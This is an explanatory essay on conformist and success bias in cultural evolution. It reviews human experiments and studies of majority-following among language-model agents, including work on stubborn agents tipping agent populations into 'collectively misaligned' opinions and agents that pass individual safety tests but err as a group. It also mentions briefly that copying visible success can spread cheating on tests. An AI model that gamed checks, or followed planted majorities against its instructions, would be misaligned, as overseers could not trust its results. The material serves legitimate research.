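A meme, in the original sense, is a unit of culture that spreads by imitation. One objection to comparing AI agents with people is that people may be highly open to memes because of how they evolved, while agents need not be. Human trial and error is slow and sometimes fatal, but an agent can often try something in a test environment and discard the result. Training has also given the agent much of what a human child must learn from others.

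The objection is strongest where an agent can check a claim itself. For example, a capable agent can test a note's claim that a command fixes an error by running the command. In Le's terms, c may be high but checking takes little effort, and false copies should not last under those conditions. Muthukrishna and colleagues found that people with higher IQ scores copied less, which also suggests that capability reduces the need to copy.

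Agents that share weights have a further reason not to copy each other, because their errors can be correlated. If the errors of any two peers have a correlation of r, averaging n peers' estimates is only as accurate as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten peers are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones. If their errors are identical, the average is no more accurate than a single estimate, which an agent with the same weights can produce itself.

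One reply is that people may be less open to memes than the objection assumes. *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* reports that, in experiments by several research groups, people copied others less than would have served them best. The most intelligent participants in Muthukrishna and colleagues' study did not simply ignore others, either. Conformist bias was weakest at middling IQ scores and stronger among the highest scorers, who may have been using it strategically.

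*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) found no clear relationship between a language model's capability and how much it conforms, and the weakest model it tested conformed least. The paper's explanation is that training methods matter more than general ability. If so, developers could make agents more or less open to influence.

Agents with the same weights can also have very different information, because one may have run a test or read a file that another has not. A peer's observations can therefore be useful even though shared weights make its reasoning redundant. This is why notes from agents further along were useful on the wikis.

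Checking takes time and computing power. In Le's example, some people keep copying without checking because other people's checks make this fairly safe. Farlow, Rush and Ceruti, writing for the 2022 research programme AI Safety Camp, argue that imitation can be an agent's best strategy when exploration is difficult and rewards are rare. Long tasks with a single pass or fail at the end often meet these conditions.

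Some variants cannot be checked in this way. An agent cannot find out by experiment whether "#4" is a better label than "R4", because the better label is whichever one the other agents use. Goals can be similarly hard to check. An agent can test whether a method achieves a goal, and it can compare the goal with its instructions, but if the instructions don't cover it or are vague, there may be no outside fact to test the goal against. An agent could therefore be easy to influence about what a program should be for, even if it is very hard to mislead about whether the program works.

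## Conformist bias: the model and the human evidence

A learner who cannot check whether a label or a goal is the right one can still see how many others have adopted it. A learner with conformist bias is disproportionately likely to adopt the most common one. Boyd and Richerson (1985) modeled what happens when everyone learns this way. Researchers still dispute whether people do, partly because they disagree about what would count as experimental evidence.

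### The three-demonstrator rule

Suppose a large population has two variants, A and B, and A's share is p. Each learner observes three random demonstrators, the smallest number that can split into a majority and a minority, as the online tutorial *Model 5* notes. If all three agree, the learner copies them. If they split two to one, an unbiased learner adopts the majority variant with probability 2/3. A conformist adds D/3 to that probability, where D is the strength of the bias. Copying is unbiased at D = 0, and the learner always follows the majority at D = 1.

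| Demonstrators with A | Chance of seeing this | Chance of adopting A |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | p³ | 1 |
| 2 | 3p²(1 − p) | 2/3 + D/3 |
| 1 | 3p(1 − p)² | 1/3 − D/3 |
| 0 | (1 − p)³ | 0 |

To find A's expected share in the next round, p′, multiply the two chances in each row and add up the results. The terms without D add up to p, since unbiased copying leaves the expected share unchanged. The terms with D are Dp²(1 − p) − Dp(1 − p)², which simplifies to Dp(1 − p)(2p − 1). The rule is therefore:

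p′ = p + Dp(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The factor 2p − 1 is positive when A is in the majority and negative when it is in the minority. The factor p(1 − p) appears because the bias matters only when the demonstrators disagree, which happens with probability 3p(1 − p).

With D = 0.5, a learner who sees a two-to-one split follows the majority five times in six. A variant with a 40% share falls to 37.6% in one round, and one with a 60% share rises to 62.4%. The change speeds up after the first few rounds, and a variant that starts at 60% reaches about 97% after ten.

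The share stops changing at 0, one half and 1. The point at one half is unstable. With D = 0.5, any small lead over 50% grows by about a quarter each round, and in a real population, drift will soon create such a lead. The points at 0 and 1 are stable because a small minority shrinks until it disappears.

### What the rule does to a population

When a variant is rare, each round multiplies its share by roughly 1 − D. With D = 0.5, a variant held by 1% of the population falls to about 0.5% in the next round, whether it is a harmful fad or a better arrow. Conformity therefore protects a group from bad novelties but also blocks useful ones. To spread from a low share, the better arrow would need an advantage that, on its own, would more than double its users every round.

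Conformist bias also makes people within a group alike and groups different from one another. If variant A starts at 55% in one isolated village and 45% in another, it will take over the first and vanish from the second.

Contact between groups works against this. Suppose that each demonstrator has a 5% chance of coming from the other village. Under unbiased copying, the difference between the villages shrinks by a tenth each round. With D = 0.5, the villages can instead settle at about 91% and 9%, because conformity removes the imported variant as fast as contact brings it in. But if D is below about one third with the same contact, a single variant eventually takes over both villages.

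Henrich and Boyd (1998), in *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences*, proposed that conformity helps to explain why neighbouring peoples stay different. The Nuer and the Dinka of southern Sudan lived in similar environments with the same technology, but the Dinka kept about nine cows per bull and the Nuer two. After 1820 the Nuer conquered Dinka land, and more than a century later no Nuer had become Dinka. Henrich and Boyd took this as evidence against environmental explanations. They accepted that groups could also stay different because people punish those who break norms, or because it is difficult to switch from one working way of life to another.

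### More variants and anticonformity

Many cultural choices involve more than two variants. Denton, Liberman and Feldman (2022), in *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity*, extended the rule to any number of them. For learners who see three demonstrators, the share of variant i changes as follows:

pᵢ′ = pᵢ + Dpᵢ(pᵢ − S)

Here S is the sum of the squared shares, which is also the probability that two random individuals hold the same variant. A variant grows only if its share is larger than S. Suppose three variants have shares of 40%, 35% and 25%, with D = 0.5. S is 34.5%, so the shares become 41.1%, 35.1% and 23.8%. The second variant gains slightly at first, but as the leader grows, S rises above the second variant's share, and that variant starts to decline too. The variant that is most common at the start always takes over eventually, even if it started without a majority.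 If several variants tie for most common, they end up dividing the population equally.

Anticonformity, the preference for rare variants, corresponds to a negative D. With three demonstrators, it leads to equal shares for all the variants, which is one reason to track each variant separately. If farmers use two fertilisers and a third appears, a model that tracks only "new" and "not new" predicts that anticonformists will bring the new one to a share of a half, but the correct share is a third.

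Learners who see more than three demonstrators may respond differently to a narrow majority than to an overwhelming one. Denton and colleagues showed that if these learners always conform to some degree, the outcome is the same as with three demonstrators. Anticonformists, however, can produce endless cycles or chaotic changes in how common each variant is. Learners who conform to some majorities and avoid others can also keep several variants in the population at stable but unequal shares.

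Conformity needs a different definition when opinions lie on a scale. Some earlier models assumed that conformists move towards the average. Heinrich Mora, Denton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity to continuous and discrete ordinal traits*, instead defined the popular values as those closest to other people's. If five people estimate a quantity at 0 and five at 100, the average is 50, but the popular values are 0 and 100. Denton, Feldman and Johannemann (2026), in *Conformity to popular, not average, opinions*, compared the two approaches on data from an experiment. Participants estimated the correlation in a scatter plot, saw up to three other estimates and could then revise their own. A preference for clustered estimates fitted the revisions better than averaging did under many of the conditions. In simulations, it also often moved populations towards the ends of the scale faster.

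### When conformity should evolve

Following the majority helps when most people are doing the right thing. If 70% of a population has the better behaviour, a learner who copies one random demonstrator has a 70% chance of acquiring it, while a learner who copies the majority of three random demonstrators has a 78% chance. If only 30% has it, copying the majority reduces the learner's chance from 30% to 22%.

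Boyd and Richerson showed that natural selection can favour conformity when conditions differ from place to place. The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby objected that conditions also change over time. After a change, the newly useful behaviour is rare, and a conformist bias strong enough to keep groups different would also stop that behaviour from spreading.

Henrich and Boyd tested this objection in simulations where conditions varied in both ways. Each of several groups lived in one of two environments, which suited different behaviours, and a group's environment could switch in any generation. Individuals relied on their own evidence if it was clear enough and otherwise copied others. Some then moved to another group, and individuals whose behaviour didn't suit their environment were less likely to survive. Genes determined how much individuals relied on copying and how strongly they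 conformed, with 20 possible levels of each. At the start, 99.99% of individuals learned only for themselves and had no conformist bias.

In 152 simulations, each lasting 300,000 generations, strong conformity evolved under most conditions. D came close to its maximum when the environment switched in 2% to 20% of generations and stayed above 0.8 until the rate reached about 40%. Reliance on copying was much more sensitive to the switching rate. Individuals copied 67% of the time when the environment switched in 2% of generations, but only 20% of the time when it switched in 30%. They mostly learned for themselves when the environment switched often, which probably explains why Tooby's problem did not arise. Individual learners made the newly useful behaviour common again, and conformists then copied it.

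Conformity evolved less strongly without migration, because most neighbours already had the right behaviour, so copying a random one worked nearly as well as copying the majority. It was also weaker when individual learning was close to guesswork, because the majority was then only slightly more reliable than one person.

Later models have been less favourable to conformity. *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors* (Manning, Thompson and Morgan, 2024) reviews this work and reports that several models favour only moderate conformity. In one where conformity could evolve without restriction, it grew stronger during stable periods until the population could no longer adapt to the next change and tended towards extinction. *Combining Conformist and Payoff Bias in Cultural Evolution* (Hong) also found that an intermediate level may be best when learners can see payoffs as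 well. *The Evolution of Facultative Conformity Based on Similarity* (Efferson, Lalive and colleagues, 2016) points out that conformity does harm when a learner needs a different behaviour from the demonstrators, because the right behaviour is likely to be rare among them.

A stable difference between two groups is also weak evidence that their members have a conformist bias. Models by Morgan and Thompson suggest that a leaning shared by all learners tends to override conformity, so that every group ends up with the same variant unless conformity is strong. Manning and colleagues add that researchers have reported conformity in primates, birds and fruit flies, although lasting traditions on the human scale are rare in other species. In their model, arbitrary differences between groups lasted when groups rewarded members who followed the local norm or punished those who did not.

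### What Asch's experiments measured

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The task was easy, but everyone else in the room was working for Asch, and on most trials they all gave the same wrong answer aloud. Participants went along with them about a third of the time. Boyd and Richerson have often cited these experiments, according to Cognition and Culture's *On conformism among social psychologists*.

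The line-judging experiments are strong evidence that people follow majorities, because people who judge the lines alone hardly ever get them wrong. But the experiments do not show conformist bias, which would mean giving the majority's answer more often than its share among the people the participant heard. All of those people gave the wrong answer, so its share was 100%. An unbiased copier would have given it every time, and participants gave it far less often. No result of this design could have revealed the bias, because no one can give an answer more than 100% of the time. Detecting it requires divided groups in which the majority's share varies.

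The experiments don't rule the bias out either. Participants could see the right answer for themselves, and even a strong conformist may trust clear evidence over other people. They also answered in public, so some may have repeated a claim they did not believe. The reassessment discussed in Cognition and Culture describes participants as trying to respect several values and relationships at once, which is different from trying to learn what is true.

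### Are people conformist in the strict sense?

Social psychologists would probably count even unbiased copying as conformity, as *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* notes. To reduce the confusion, Nicolas Claidière and Andrew Whiten proposed the terms "hyper-conformity" for conformist bias, "linear conformity" for unbiased copying, and "weak conformity" for following the majority less often than its share would predict. Evidence from them and other sceptics suggests that people are usually linear or weak conformists.

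Eriksson and Coultas (2009), in *Are people really conformist-biased?*, argue that social psychology gives conformist bias little support. They cite Bibb Latané and Sharon Wolf's theory that a group's influence grows more slowly than its size. If influence grew with the square root of group size, eight people would have only twice the influence of two, and a learner would side with the eight 67% of the time, which is less than their 80% share of the ten people. An earlier study by Coultas varied how many people had balanced their keyboard covers on top of their computers, which few people normally do. Participants copied this placement disproportionately only when the majority was very large.

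Claidière, Bowler and Whiten (2012), in *Evidence for Weak or Linear Conformity but Not for Hyper-Conformity*, ran an experiment at Edinburgh Zoo. Visitors could answer a question about science or animals by writing or drawing on a card, with a small prize for the best responses. Sixteen earlier cards hung above the desk, and the researchers varied how many of these were written and how many drawn. They collected 1,105 cards over 35 sessions and analysed 738 after excluding scribbles and other very poor answers. The share of answers that were mostly text was 38% when the display held only drawings, 69% when it was half text and about 93% when it was all text. The response curve was close to a straight line, and its slight bend was the reverse of the S-shape that conformist bias produces.

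Visitors' preferences for writing or drawing do not seem to be hiding an S-shaped response. If some visitors would have written, or drawn, regardless of what was on display, their numbers can be estimated from the two extreme conditions. The remaining visitors wrote about 45% of the time when a quarter of the display was text, and 75% of the time when three quarters was. Conformists with no preference for writing would have written less than 25% of the time in the first case and more than 75% in the second.

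Laboratory tasks with a right answer have given conformist bias more support, though not consistently. In a 2005 experiment by Richard McElreath and colleagues, most participants ignored what others did, and the rest were unbiased or slightly conformist. In 2008 Charles Efferson and colleagues found a conformist bias on average, but some participants were not conformists. Thomas Morgan and colleagues asked people in 2012 whether two rotated shapes were the same. They found a conformist bias, and their results supported all nine hypotheses they had drawn from evolutionary theory.

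The highest figures come from Muthukrishna and colleagues, who classed 97% of their participants as conformist when the task was to pick the longest of two to six lines. In a second experiment, with only two lines, the figure was 91%, or 85% without a correction for the random answers the researchers had added. The difference fits a model by Nakahashi, Wakano and Henrich (2012), which predicts stronger conformity when there are more variants. For example, if 51% of people wear black shirts, that is about what chance would produce when shirts come in two colours, but a strong sign that people prefer black when they come in ten. Most experiments offer two options, so they may underestimate the bias.

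Muthukrishna and colleagues make two arguments in reply to Eriksson and Coultas. First, the sceptical studies used tasks with no right answer and did not pay for good performance, whereas the evolutionary models concern choices with real consequences. This criticism still partly applies to the zoo experiment, because visitors could win a prize but did not know what the judges wanted. Second, the sceptics assumed learners had no prior opinion. People who have already formed a judgement need a larger majority to change their minds, which shifts the response curve sideways even if they are conformists.

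This second reply has a weakness, because Muthukrishna and colleagues classified people by the steepness of their response curves and did not require adoption to exceed the majority's share. In their fitted curve for two lines, a person who saw 80% of the others choose an option had a 59% chance of switching to it, which is weak conformity in Claidière and Whiten's terms. With six lines the chance was over 99%, well above the share. The case for strict conformist bias is therefore good when people choose among many options and one of them is right. The case for two options remains open, because the 59% reflects both the group's influence and what participants had seen for themselves. Showing participants the choices of others but never the lines would separate the two.

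Age may also matter. Manning and colleagues cite a study in which children aged three and four went against the majority unless it was unanimous, while seven-year-olds conformed strongly. In another study, the tendency to conform was not significant until the early teens.

Claidière and colleagues suggest that strict conformity could be more common where people want to fit in than where they want to be correct, but few experiments have tested this. They also question whether people need strict conformity to become alike. They calculate that if each session's cards at the zoo had supplied the next session's display, a display that began with only drawings would have ended up about 80% text, because visitors combined linear copying with a mild preference for writing. Eriksson, Cownden and Strimling (2017), in *Social learning may lead to population level conformity*, describe another way people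 could become alike. Their learners observe one demonstrator at a time, so they never see a majority, but each observation changes how likely they are to use a behaviour. Depending on how learners update these likelihoods, the population can still move towards whatever behaviour is common.

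## Majority-following among AI agents

Measuring a response curve in people takes many participants, because a person who has answered a question remembers it. An AI agent doesn't remember earlier answers unless its designers give it a memory, so researchers can repeat a question and change only how many others hold each view. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) did this with nine language models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, such as "globalism" and "nationalism".

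Each population had 50 agents, all running on the same model. At each step, a program picked one agent at random, showed it a shuffled list of the other 49 with their current opinions, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agents had no memory and did not see their own previous answers. The prompt offered no reward for agreement and no arguments for either side.

### The response curve

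For almost every model and pair, the probability that an agent chose opinion A followed the same formula:

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh β(m + h)]

Here m is A's share minus B's share, so a 70–30 split in favour of A gives a margin of 0.4. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, which keeps P between 0 and 1. The number β measures how strongly the majority influences the choice, and at β = 0 both options are equally likely. The number h is the model's own leaning, in the same units as the margin. A leaning of 0.2 towards A has the same effect as ten agents in every hundred switching from B to A.

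For an agent with no leaning, the formula gives these probabilities of choosing the majority opinion:

| Majority's share | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 60% | 69% |
| 70% | 60% | 69% | 83% |
| 90% | 69% | 83% | 96% |
| 100% | 73% | 88% | 98% |

A β above 1 corresponds to conformist bias. Near an even split, the expected margin among new choices is β times the current margin, so a small lead grows if β is above 1 and shrinks if β is below 1. With β = 2, the lead doubles if everyone chooses again at once. The three-demonstrator rule can enlarge a small lead by at most half, even when learners always follow the majority, because the majority among three demonstrators often differs from the majority in the population.

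The match with conformist bias fails only when the majority is nearly unanimous. Since tanh never reaches 1, an agent with β = 2 still departs from a unanimous group about 2% of the time. An agent with β between 0 and 1 follows the majority but without conformist bias.

### Stuck against its own leaning

Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to align with the others. De Marzo and colleagues could therefore use a known result about when such a system gets stuck.

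Suppose the agents lean towards A but most of them currently hold B. On average, opinion stops changing when new choices reproduce the existing margin, that is, when m = tanh β(m + h). If B leads by x, the leaning towards A that would exactly balance this lead is:

h = x − artanh(x)/β

Here artanh is the inverse of tanh. The term artanh(x)/β is the part of B's lead that offsets random departures, and the rest can resist the leaning. A bigger lead has more pull but also takes more to maintain, so resistance is greatest at an intermediate lead, x = √(1 − 1/β).

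For β = 2, that lead is 0.71, or about 85% for B and 15% for A. The formula then gives h = 0.71 − 0.44 = 0.27. A majority for B can last only if the leaning towards A is weaker than this. With a stronger leaning, the population returns to A from any starting point. A leaning of 0.27 is fairly strong, since an agent with it picks A 74% of the time when the others are evenly divided. The limit is 0.14 for β = 1.5 and 0.43 for β = 3. At β = 1 or below, a majority for B can't last against any leaning towards A.

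When the leaning is below the limit, the outcome depends on the initial share of agents choosing each option. With β = 2 and a leaning of 0.2 towards A, B keeps its majority if it starts with more than about 72% of the agents, and its share settles near 94%. In a finite population, chance will eventually overturn such a majority, but the typical time this takes grows very quickly with the number of agents.

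Agents running on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, could get stuck on the starting majority's position for one pair. They always converged on "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification" when they started evenly split, but when 90% started with "biological sex classification", virtually every run ended there. Gemma's agents always returned to "renewable energy" over "fossil fuels", and agents running on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B did not get stuck on the gender pair.

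By this criterion, over 60% of the opinion pairs were at risk for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and about 30% for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Small models such as Llama 3.1 8B generally had fewer pairs at risk because the majority influenced them less. To test the theory, De Marzo and colleagues took 20 random pairs for each of the nine models and started populations with 95% of agents on the disfavoured side. The predicted boundary separated the populations that stayed on that side from those that returned to the favoured one.

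The researchers call a stuck population "collectively misaligned", meaning only that it holds the opposite opinion from the one it would reach from an even start. Some opinion pairs, such as "cats" and "dogs", have no moral content. The agents only stated opinions, in replies of a few words, so the results do not show that a majority could change an agent's actions or goals. The wording of the prompt also mattered. The S-shape persisted across five versions, but some pairs may be at risk under one version and safe under another.

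### Tipping a population

De Marzo and colleagues also tested whether stubborn agents, which never changed their opinion, could flip a population. They added these agents and later removed them. On the gender pair, 35 stubborn agents flipped 50 ordinary ones, which kept the new opinion after the removal. On energy, even 225 stubborn agents had only a temporary effect.

The change can last even if no agent remembers it. Once the stubborn agents have left, the others see only one another, so their new majority sustains itself. Reversing the change then requires pushing the population back past a tipping point in the other direction. Physicists call this dependence on past conditions hysteresis.

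The number of stubborn agents needed to flip a population depends on β and h. With β = 2 and no leaning, the theory predicts that about 10 would flip a population of 50. If the population leans towards its current opinion by 0.2, it takes about 20. In some of the cases De Marzo and colleagues studied, the tipping point was below 10% of the ordinary population.

The researchers argue that agents could therefore pass safety tests individually and still go wrong as a group. The mechanism makes this plausible for stated opinions. However, the researchers estimated each leaning from choices agents made while seeing the list, and the same model might answer differently without a list.

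### Agreement among a thousand agents

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, had already found this response curve in most of ten models from the Claude, GPT and Llama families. *Science Advances* published the paper in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*. The agents chose between two meaningless letters, and the program swapped the letters at random to cancel any preference for one of them, so h was effectively zero.

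The populations started evenly divided, and each agent chose about ten times. In groups of 50, agents running on GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus reached complete agreement in all 20 runs, while those running on GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did.

A β above 1 is not enough for complete agreement. When everyone else has chosen the same letter, an agent still picks the other one with a probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of N agents has about N × e^(−2β) dissenters at any time. Complete agreement is easy to reach when that number is below one, which requires β to be above ½ ln N. This threshold is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

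In most models, β also fell as the group grew, so each model had a group size beyond which agreement became very unlikely. This was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo, although the GPT-4 Turbo result at that size comes from a single run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group in the study.

The title compares these groups with informal human ones, which some anthropologists think rarely hold together above 150 to 300 people. The comparison is loose because people in such groups maintain relationships, whereas the agents read a list of letters. De Marzo himself told Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, that majority-following is a basic ingredient of coordination but not coordination itself.

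Majority-following can also spread poor choices. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* gives the example of coding agents that keep choosing an inefficient function because it is already common in the code.

Group size may have a different effect in newer models. When De Marzo and colleagues increased the population from 20 to 500 agents in the opinion experiments, β stayed the same or rose slightly in the three models they checked, while the models' own leanings weakened. These results suggest that a larger population would be at least as easy to trap.

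### Questions with checkable answers

When a question has a right answer, an agent can use evidence besides the majority's answer. *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* (Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, 2026) adapted Asch's line experiment for 12 open models that can read images. The models matched lines, colours or numbers of dots, using only images that they always judged correctly when shown no other answers. The prompt then listed up to ten wrong answers from supposed other participants.

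All the models made errors under this influence, and some gave the wrong answer almost every time. In most models the error rate kept rising as the group grew, but in a few larger ones it levelled off once the group had given three or four wrong answers, as it tends to in people. Conformity also rose steadily as the two colours became harder to tell apart.

Bellina and colleagues also used divided groups, which are more informative than unanimous ones like Asch's. Conformity fell markedly when one in five of the listed answers was right, and almost disappeared when half were. This suggests that the agents combined the group's answers with what they saw in the image.

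*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), however, reports conformity indistinguishable from zero in a version of Asch's experiment when the prompt did not name the experiment. Naming it made gpt-oss-120B conform but had no effect on two Llama models. Some models may therefore reproduce a famous result because they recognise it. Recognition is a less likely explanation for Bellina and colleagues' findings, since a model they tested on all three tasks conformed about as much on colours and dots as on Asch's lines.

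Models in real discussions can also read one another's reasons. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) gave teams of agents logic puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie and spies may do either. Each agent first tried to work out every character's role on its own. The team then discussed one character at a time, and agents could revise their answers after each discussion.

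Agents that began in a correct majority ended up correct over 97% of the time. Those that began in a wrong majority rarely recovered, and the rate depended on the model:

| Model | Ended up correct after starting in a wrong majority |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (in one team) | 3.6% |

Wu and colleagues interpret the weakest model's low rate as deference to the group. But an agent in a wrong majority had made the same mistake itself, and a weak model might stay wrong because it cannot solve the puzzle. Having the same agents reconsider their answers alone would show how much the group contributed.

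The debates still helped overall. The share of four-character puzzles that teams solved completely rose from 17% to 69%, although a separate supervising model settled ties in the final vote. Reversals of a wrong majority were rare, but of all the changes of mind, they were most strongly associated with a correct final result.

*From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) compared discussions among AI agents with discussions among people and found that the agents followed their peers' answers more closely than people did when revising their own. In the AI groups, following a majority with a worse answer even once could eliminate the benefit of working together.

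### Do stronger models follow majorities more?

The evidence on whether more capable models follow the majority more seems to conflict. In the experiment with meaningless letters, the strongest models followed the majority most closely. The opinion experiments gave a similar result. In three model families, the larger of two versions usually had the higher β, though the difference was pronounced in only one family. In the logic puzzles, however, the stronger models were better at escaping a wrong majority.

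These results suggest that capability increases majority-following on opinions and reduces it on facts. But another experiment on matters of taste found the opposite of what this rule predicts. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked agents running on 13 models to recommend songs. Each agent chose four of 48 new songs by title, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Only some populations could see how many recommendations each song already had.

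In the populations that saw the totals, weaker models' recommendations differed more from independent judgement. The correlation between a model's general capability and this difference was −0.85 when the songs appeared in order of popularity, and −0.55 when the totals were visible but the order was random. The difference was less than half as large for models designed to reason before answering as for the others.

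The amount of other information an agent has explains the results better than the division between opinions and facts. When an agent chooses between two meaningless letters, the list is the only information available, and more capable models use it more consistently. Models can evaluate lyrics and logic puzzles directly, and stronger models do this better. The political opinion pairs fall in between, because the prompt gave only two labels and no arguments.

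Reasoning may also contribute to the difference. In the opinion experiments, De Marzo and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning or set it to a minimum in models that allowed it. Research cited in *LLMs Trust Their Own* found that reasoning makes models less likely to accept a consensus, whether right or wrong. To separate these explanations, researchers could test the same models on letters, opinions and puzzles, with reasoning on and off.

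Even this account leaves some results unexplained. Bellina and colleagues found that a model's confidence in the right answer did not consistently protect it from following the majority once they accounted for task difficulty. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* also found no clear link between a model's capability and its tendency to conform.

A population that is less open to influence also won't necessarily correct itself. Hashemi and colleagues compared their results with an earlier experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs. In 15 of 16 human groups, popularity moved closer to the songs' independent appeal in the second half of the experiment. The AI populations showed no consistent movement of this kind. For all 13 models, when the songs appeared in order of popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than independent appeal did. The comparison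 with humans is only approximate because the people listened to the music, while the AI agents read lyrics.

### Why the wiki agents copied in proportion

OpenAI's test agents on the public wikis copied the majority roughly in proportion to its size, whereas the laboratory agents often copied it more than proportionally. Two features of the laboratory design probably explain much of the difference.

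One is the forced choice, in which the laboratory agents had to name one of two options and could not propose a third. If an agent treats the list as evidence, its best answer is always the more common option, even when the lead is small. In the same way, someone who knows that a coin lands heads 60% of the time should bet on heads every time, not six times in ten. If most agents in a group reason this way, the group's response curve will be steep.

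The wiki agents were writing notes while working on another task, and nobody asked them which username or number format was best. They may simply have continued the patterns they saw, including the mixture of forms. The measurements by De Marzo and colleagues are consistent with this explanation but do not establish it.

The other feature is the full list of opinions, which showed each laboratory agent exactly how the others were divided and contained little else. On the wikis, competing forms were scattered among questions, answers and links, so even an agent inclined to follow the majority might not have noticed which form was more common.

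Short pages also make conformist bias hard to detect. If a page contains only one example of a convention, the agent in effect sees a unanimous group, whereas a list of 49 opinions can easily show a divided group.

Every laboratory agent saw nearly the same full list, so a lead that emerged by chance influenced the whole population. On the wikis, each page could settle on its own form.

Temperature, the setting that controls randomness in a model's output, does not seem to explain the difference. Most of the laboratory agents ran at a low temperature, 0.2, which could in principle exaggerate majority-following. A model that would choose between two options 60–40 at a temperature of 1 would choose 88–12 at 0.2. But the response curves hardly changed when the researchers raised the temperature to 1.0 in the letter experiment and to 0.5 in the opinion experiment.

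The models also differed, so a firm answer would require testing the same model in both settings. For now, the laboratory values of β are most relevant to systems that show agents a tally and ask them to vote, rate or pick from a fixed list. Proportional copying is a better starting assumption for agents that write freely in shared files.

### Tests on late-2026 models

Most of this evidence comes from older models. The letter experiment used versions from 2023 and 2024, the opinion experiment used models released in 2024 and 2025, and the debate study used models from 2025.

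*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* tested six newer models in October 2026: GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled the blank in a sentence 100 times to establish which words it preferred. It then chose between pairs of words, first alone and then after reading that up to ten other participants had all picked the word it had chosen less often.

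All six models followed the group. When the group picked a word that the model itself sometimes used, the word's share of the model's choices rose by an average of 22 percentage points with one other participant and 49 with ten. With ten participants, the increase ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one sentence about the view from a summit, GPT-6 Sol always chose "breathtaking" over "spectacular" when it answered alone. After two other participants picked "spectacular", it chose that word 99 times out of 100.

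Conformity was weaker for words the model had never produced itself. Ten participants raised the share of close synonyms by 30 percentage points. In terms of the formula for opinions, even a unanimous group could not overcome the model's leaning against words with a very different meaning.

In these results, late-2026 models still follow majorities when both answers are acceptable. The groups were always unanimous, so we can't tell whether β is above 1.

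The study also suggests that small groups could lead a model to an answer it would otherwise reject through a series of plausible steps. The experiments did not test this. It would work only if accepting each step made the model more likely to accept the next, which could happen if its earlier answers stayed in its context.

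## Success bias: copying what appears to work

Besides how many agents chose each option, a shared record may show which attempts passed a test or which agent has the highest score. Learners who use these signs of success to decide what to copy have a success bias. This bias can spread a useful method long before most of the population has adopted it, but it can also spread cheating if cheating produces the same signs of success.

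### Copying a method and copying its user

The two forms of success bias, copying a variant that works well and copying a demonstrator who does well, require different information. A cook who chooses between two bread recipes by taste needs to know how each one turns out. A cook who copies a friend who wins baking prizes needs only the friend's overall record, but can't tell from that record whether the friend's flour, oven settings or habit of baking on Sundays matters.

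AI agents can copy work that succeeded or copy agents that tend to succeed. A "passed" label on a piece of code is a result for that code, while a leaderboard ranks the agents that write it. The skill files that Jha and colleagues studied fall in between, because an agent that copied a peer's file saw the reward the peer had just earned with it and took the whole file. When agents can't see results, they may copy a demonstrator that others respect, which is prestige bias.

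### From one comparison to an equation

Suppose a large population uses two methods, A and B, and A has the higher payoff. In each round, every learner compares payoffs with one other person chosen at random. If that person uses the other method and has done better, the learner switches with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff. Otherwise the learner keeps their current method.

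Let p be A's share. A share of 1 − p uses B, and each B user meets an A user with probability p. If s is the probability of switching after such a meeting, A's share in the next round is:

p′ = p + s p(1 − p)

The number s is the payoff gap multiplied by the learner's sensitivity to it. If A earns five points more than B, and each point of difference adds ten percentage points to the chance of switching, s is 0.5.

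The conformist rule has the same factor p(1 − p) but multiplies it by D(2p − 1), which is negative for any variant below 50%. Success bias multiplies it by s, which is positive for a better method at every share. A better method therefore spreads even when it is very rare, and its share then grows by a factor of about 1 + s in each round.

Biologists know this equation in another form. The replicator equation describes a population in which each type reproduces according to how well it does compared with the average:

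dp/dt = p(π_A − π̄)

Here π_A is A's payoff and π̄ is the average payoff, which equals pπ_A + (1 − p)π_B. Substituting this gives p(1 − p)(π_A − π_B), the same expression as before, and the learner's sensitivity sets the speed. Learners who compare results in pairs therefore change a population just as it would change if poor performers died and good performers had offspring.

In 1998 the economist Karl Schlag asked how a learner should respond to seeing how well one other person did. He recommended switching only to methods that had done better, with a probability proportional to the difference in results, and showed that a large population using this rule approximately follows the replicator equation.

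### The S-shaped curve

With s = 0.5, a variant that starts at 1% reaches 7% after five rounds, 41% after ten, 92% after fifteen and 99% after nineteen. Growth is slow at first because there are few users to copy, fastest at 50%, and slow again at the end because few people are left to convert. A graph of the share over time is therefore S-shaped.

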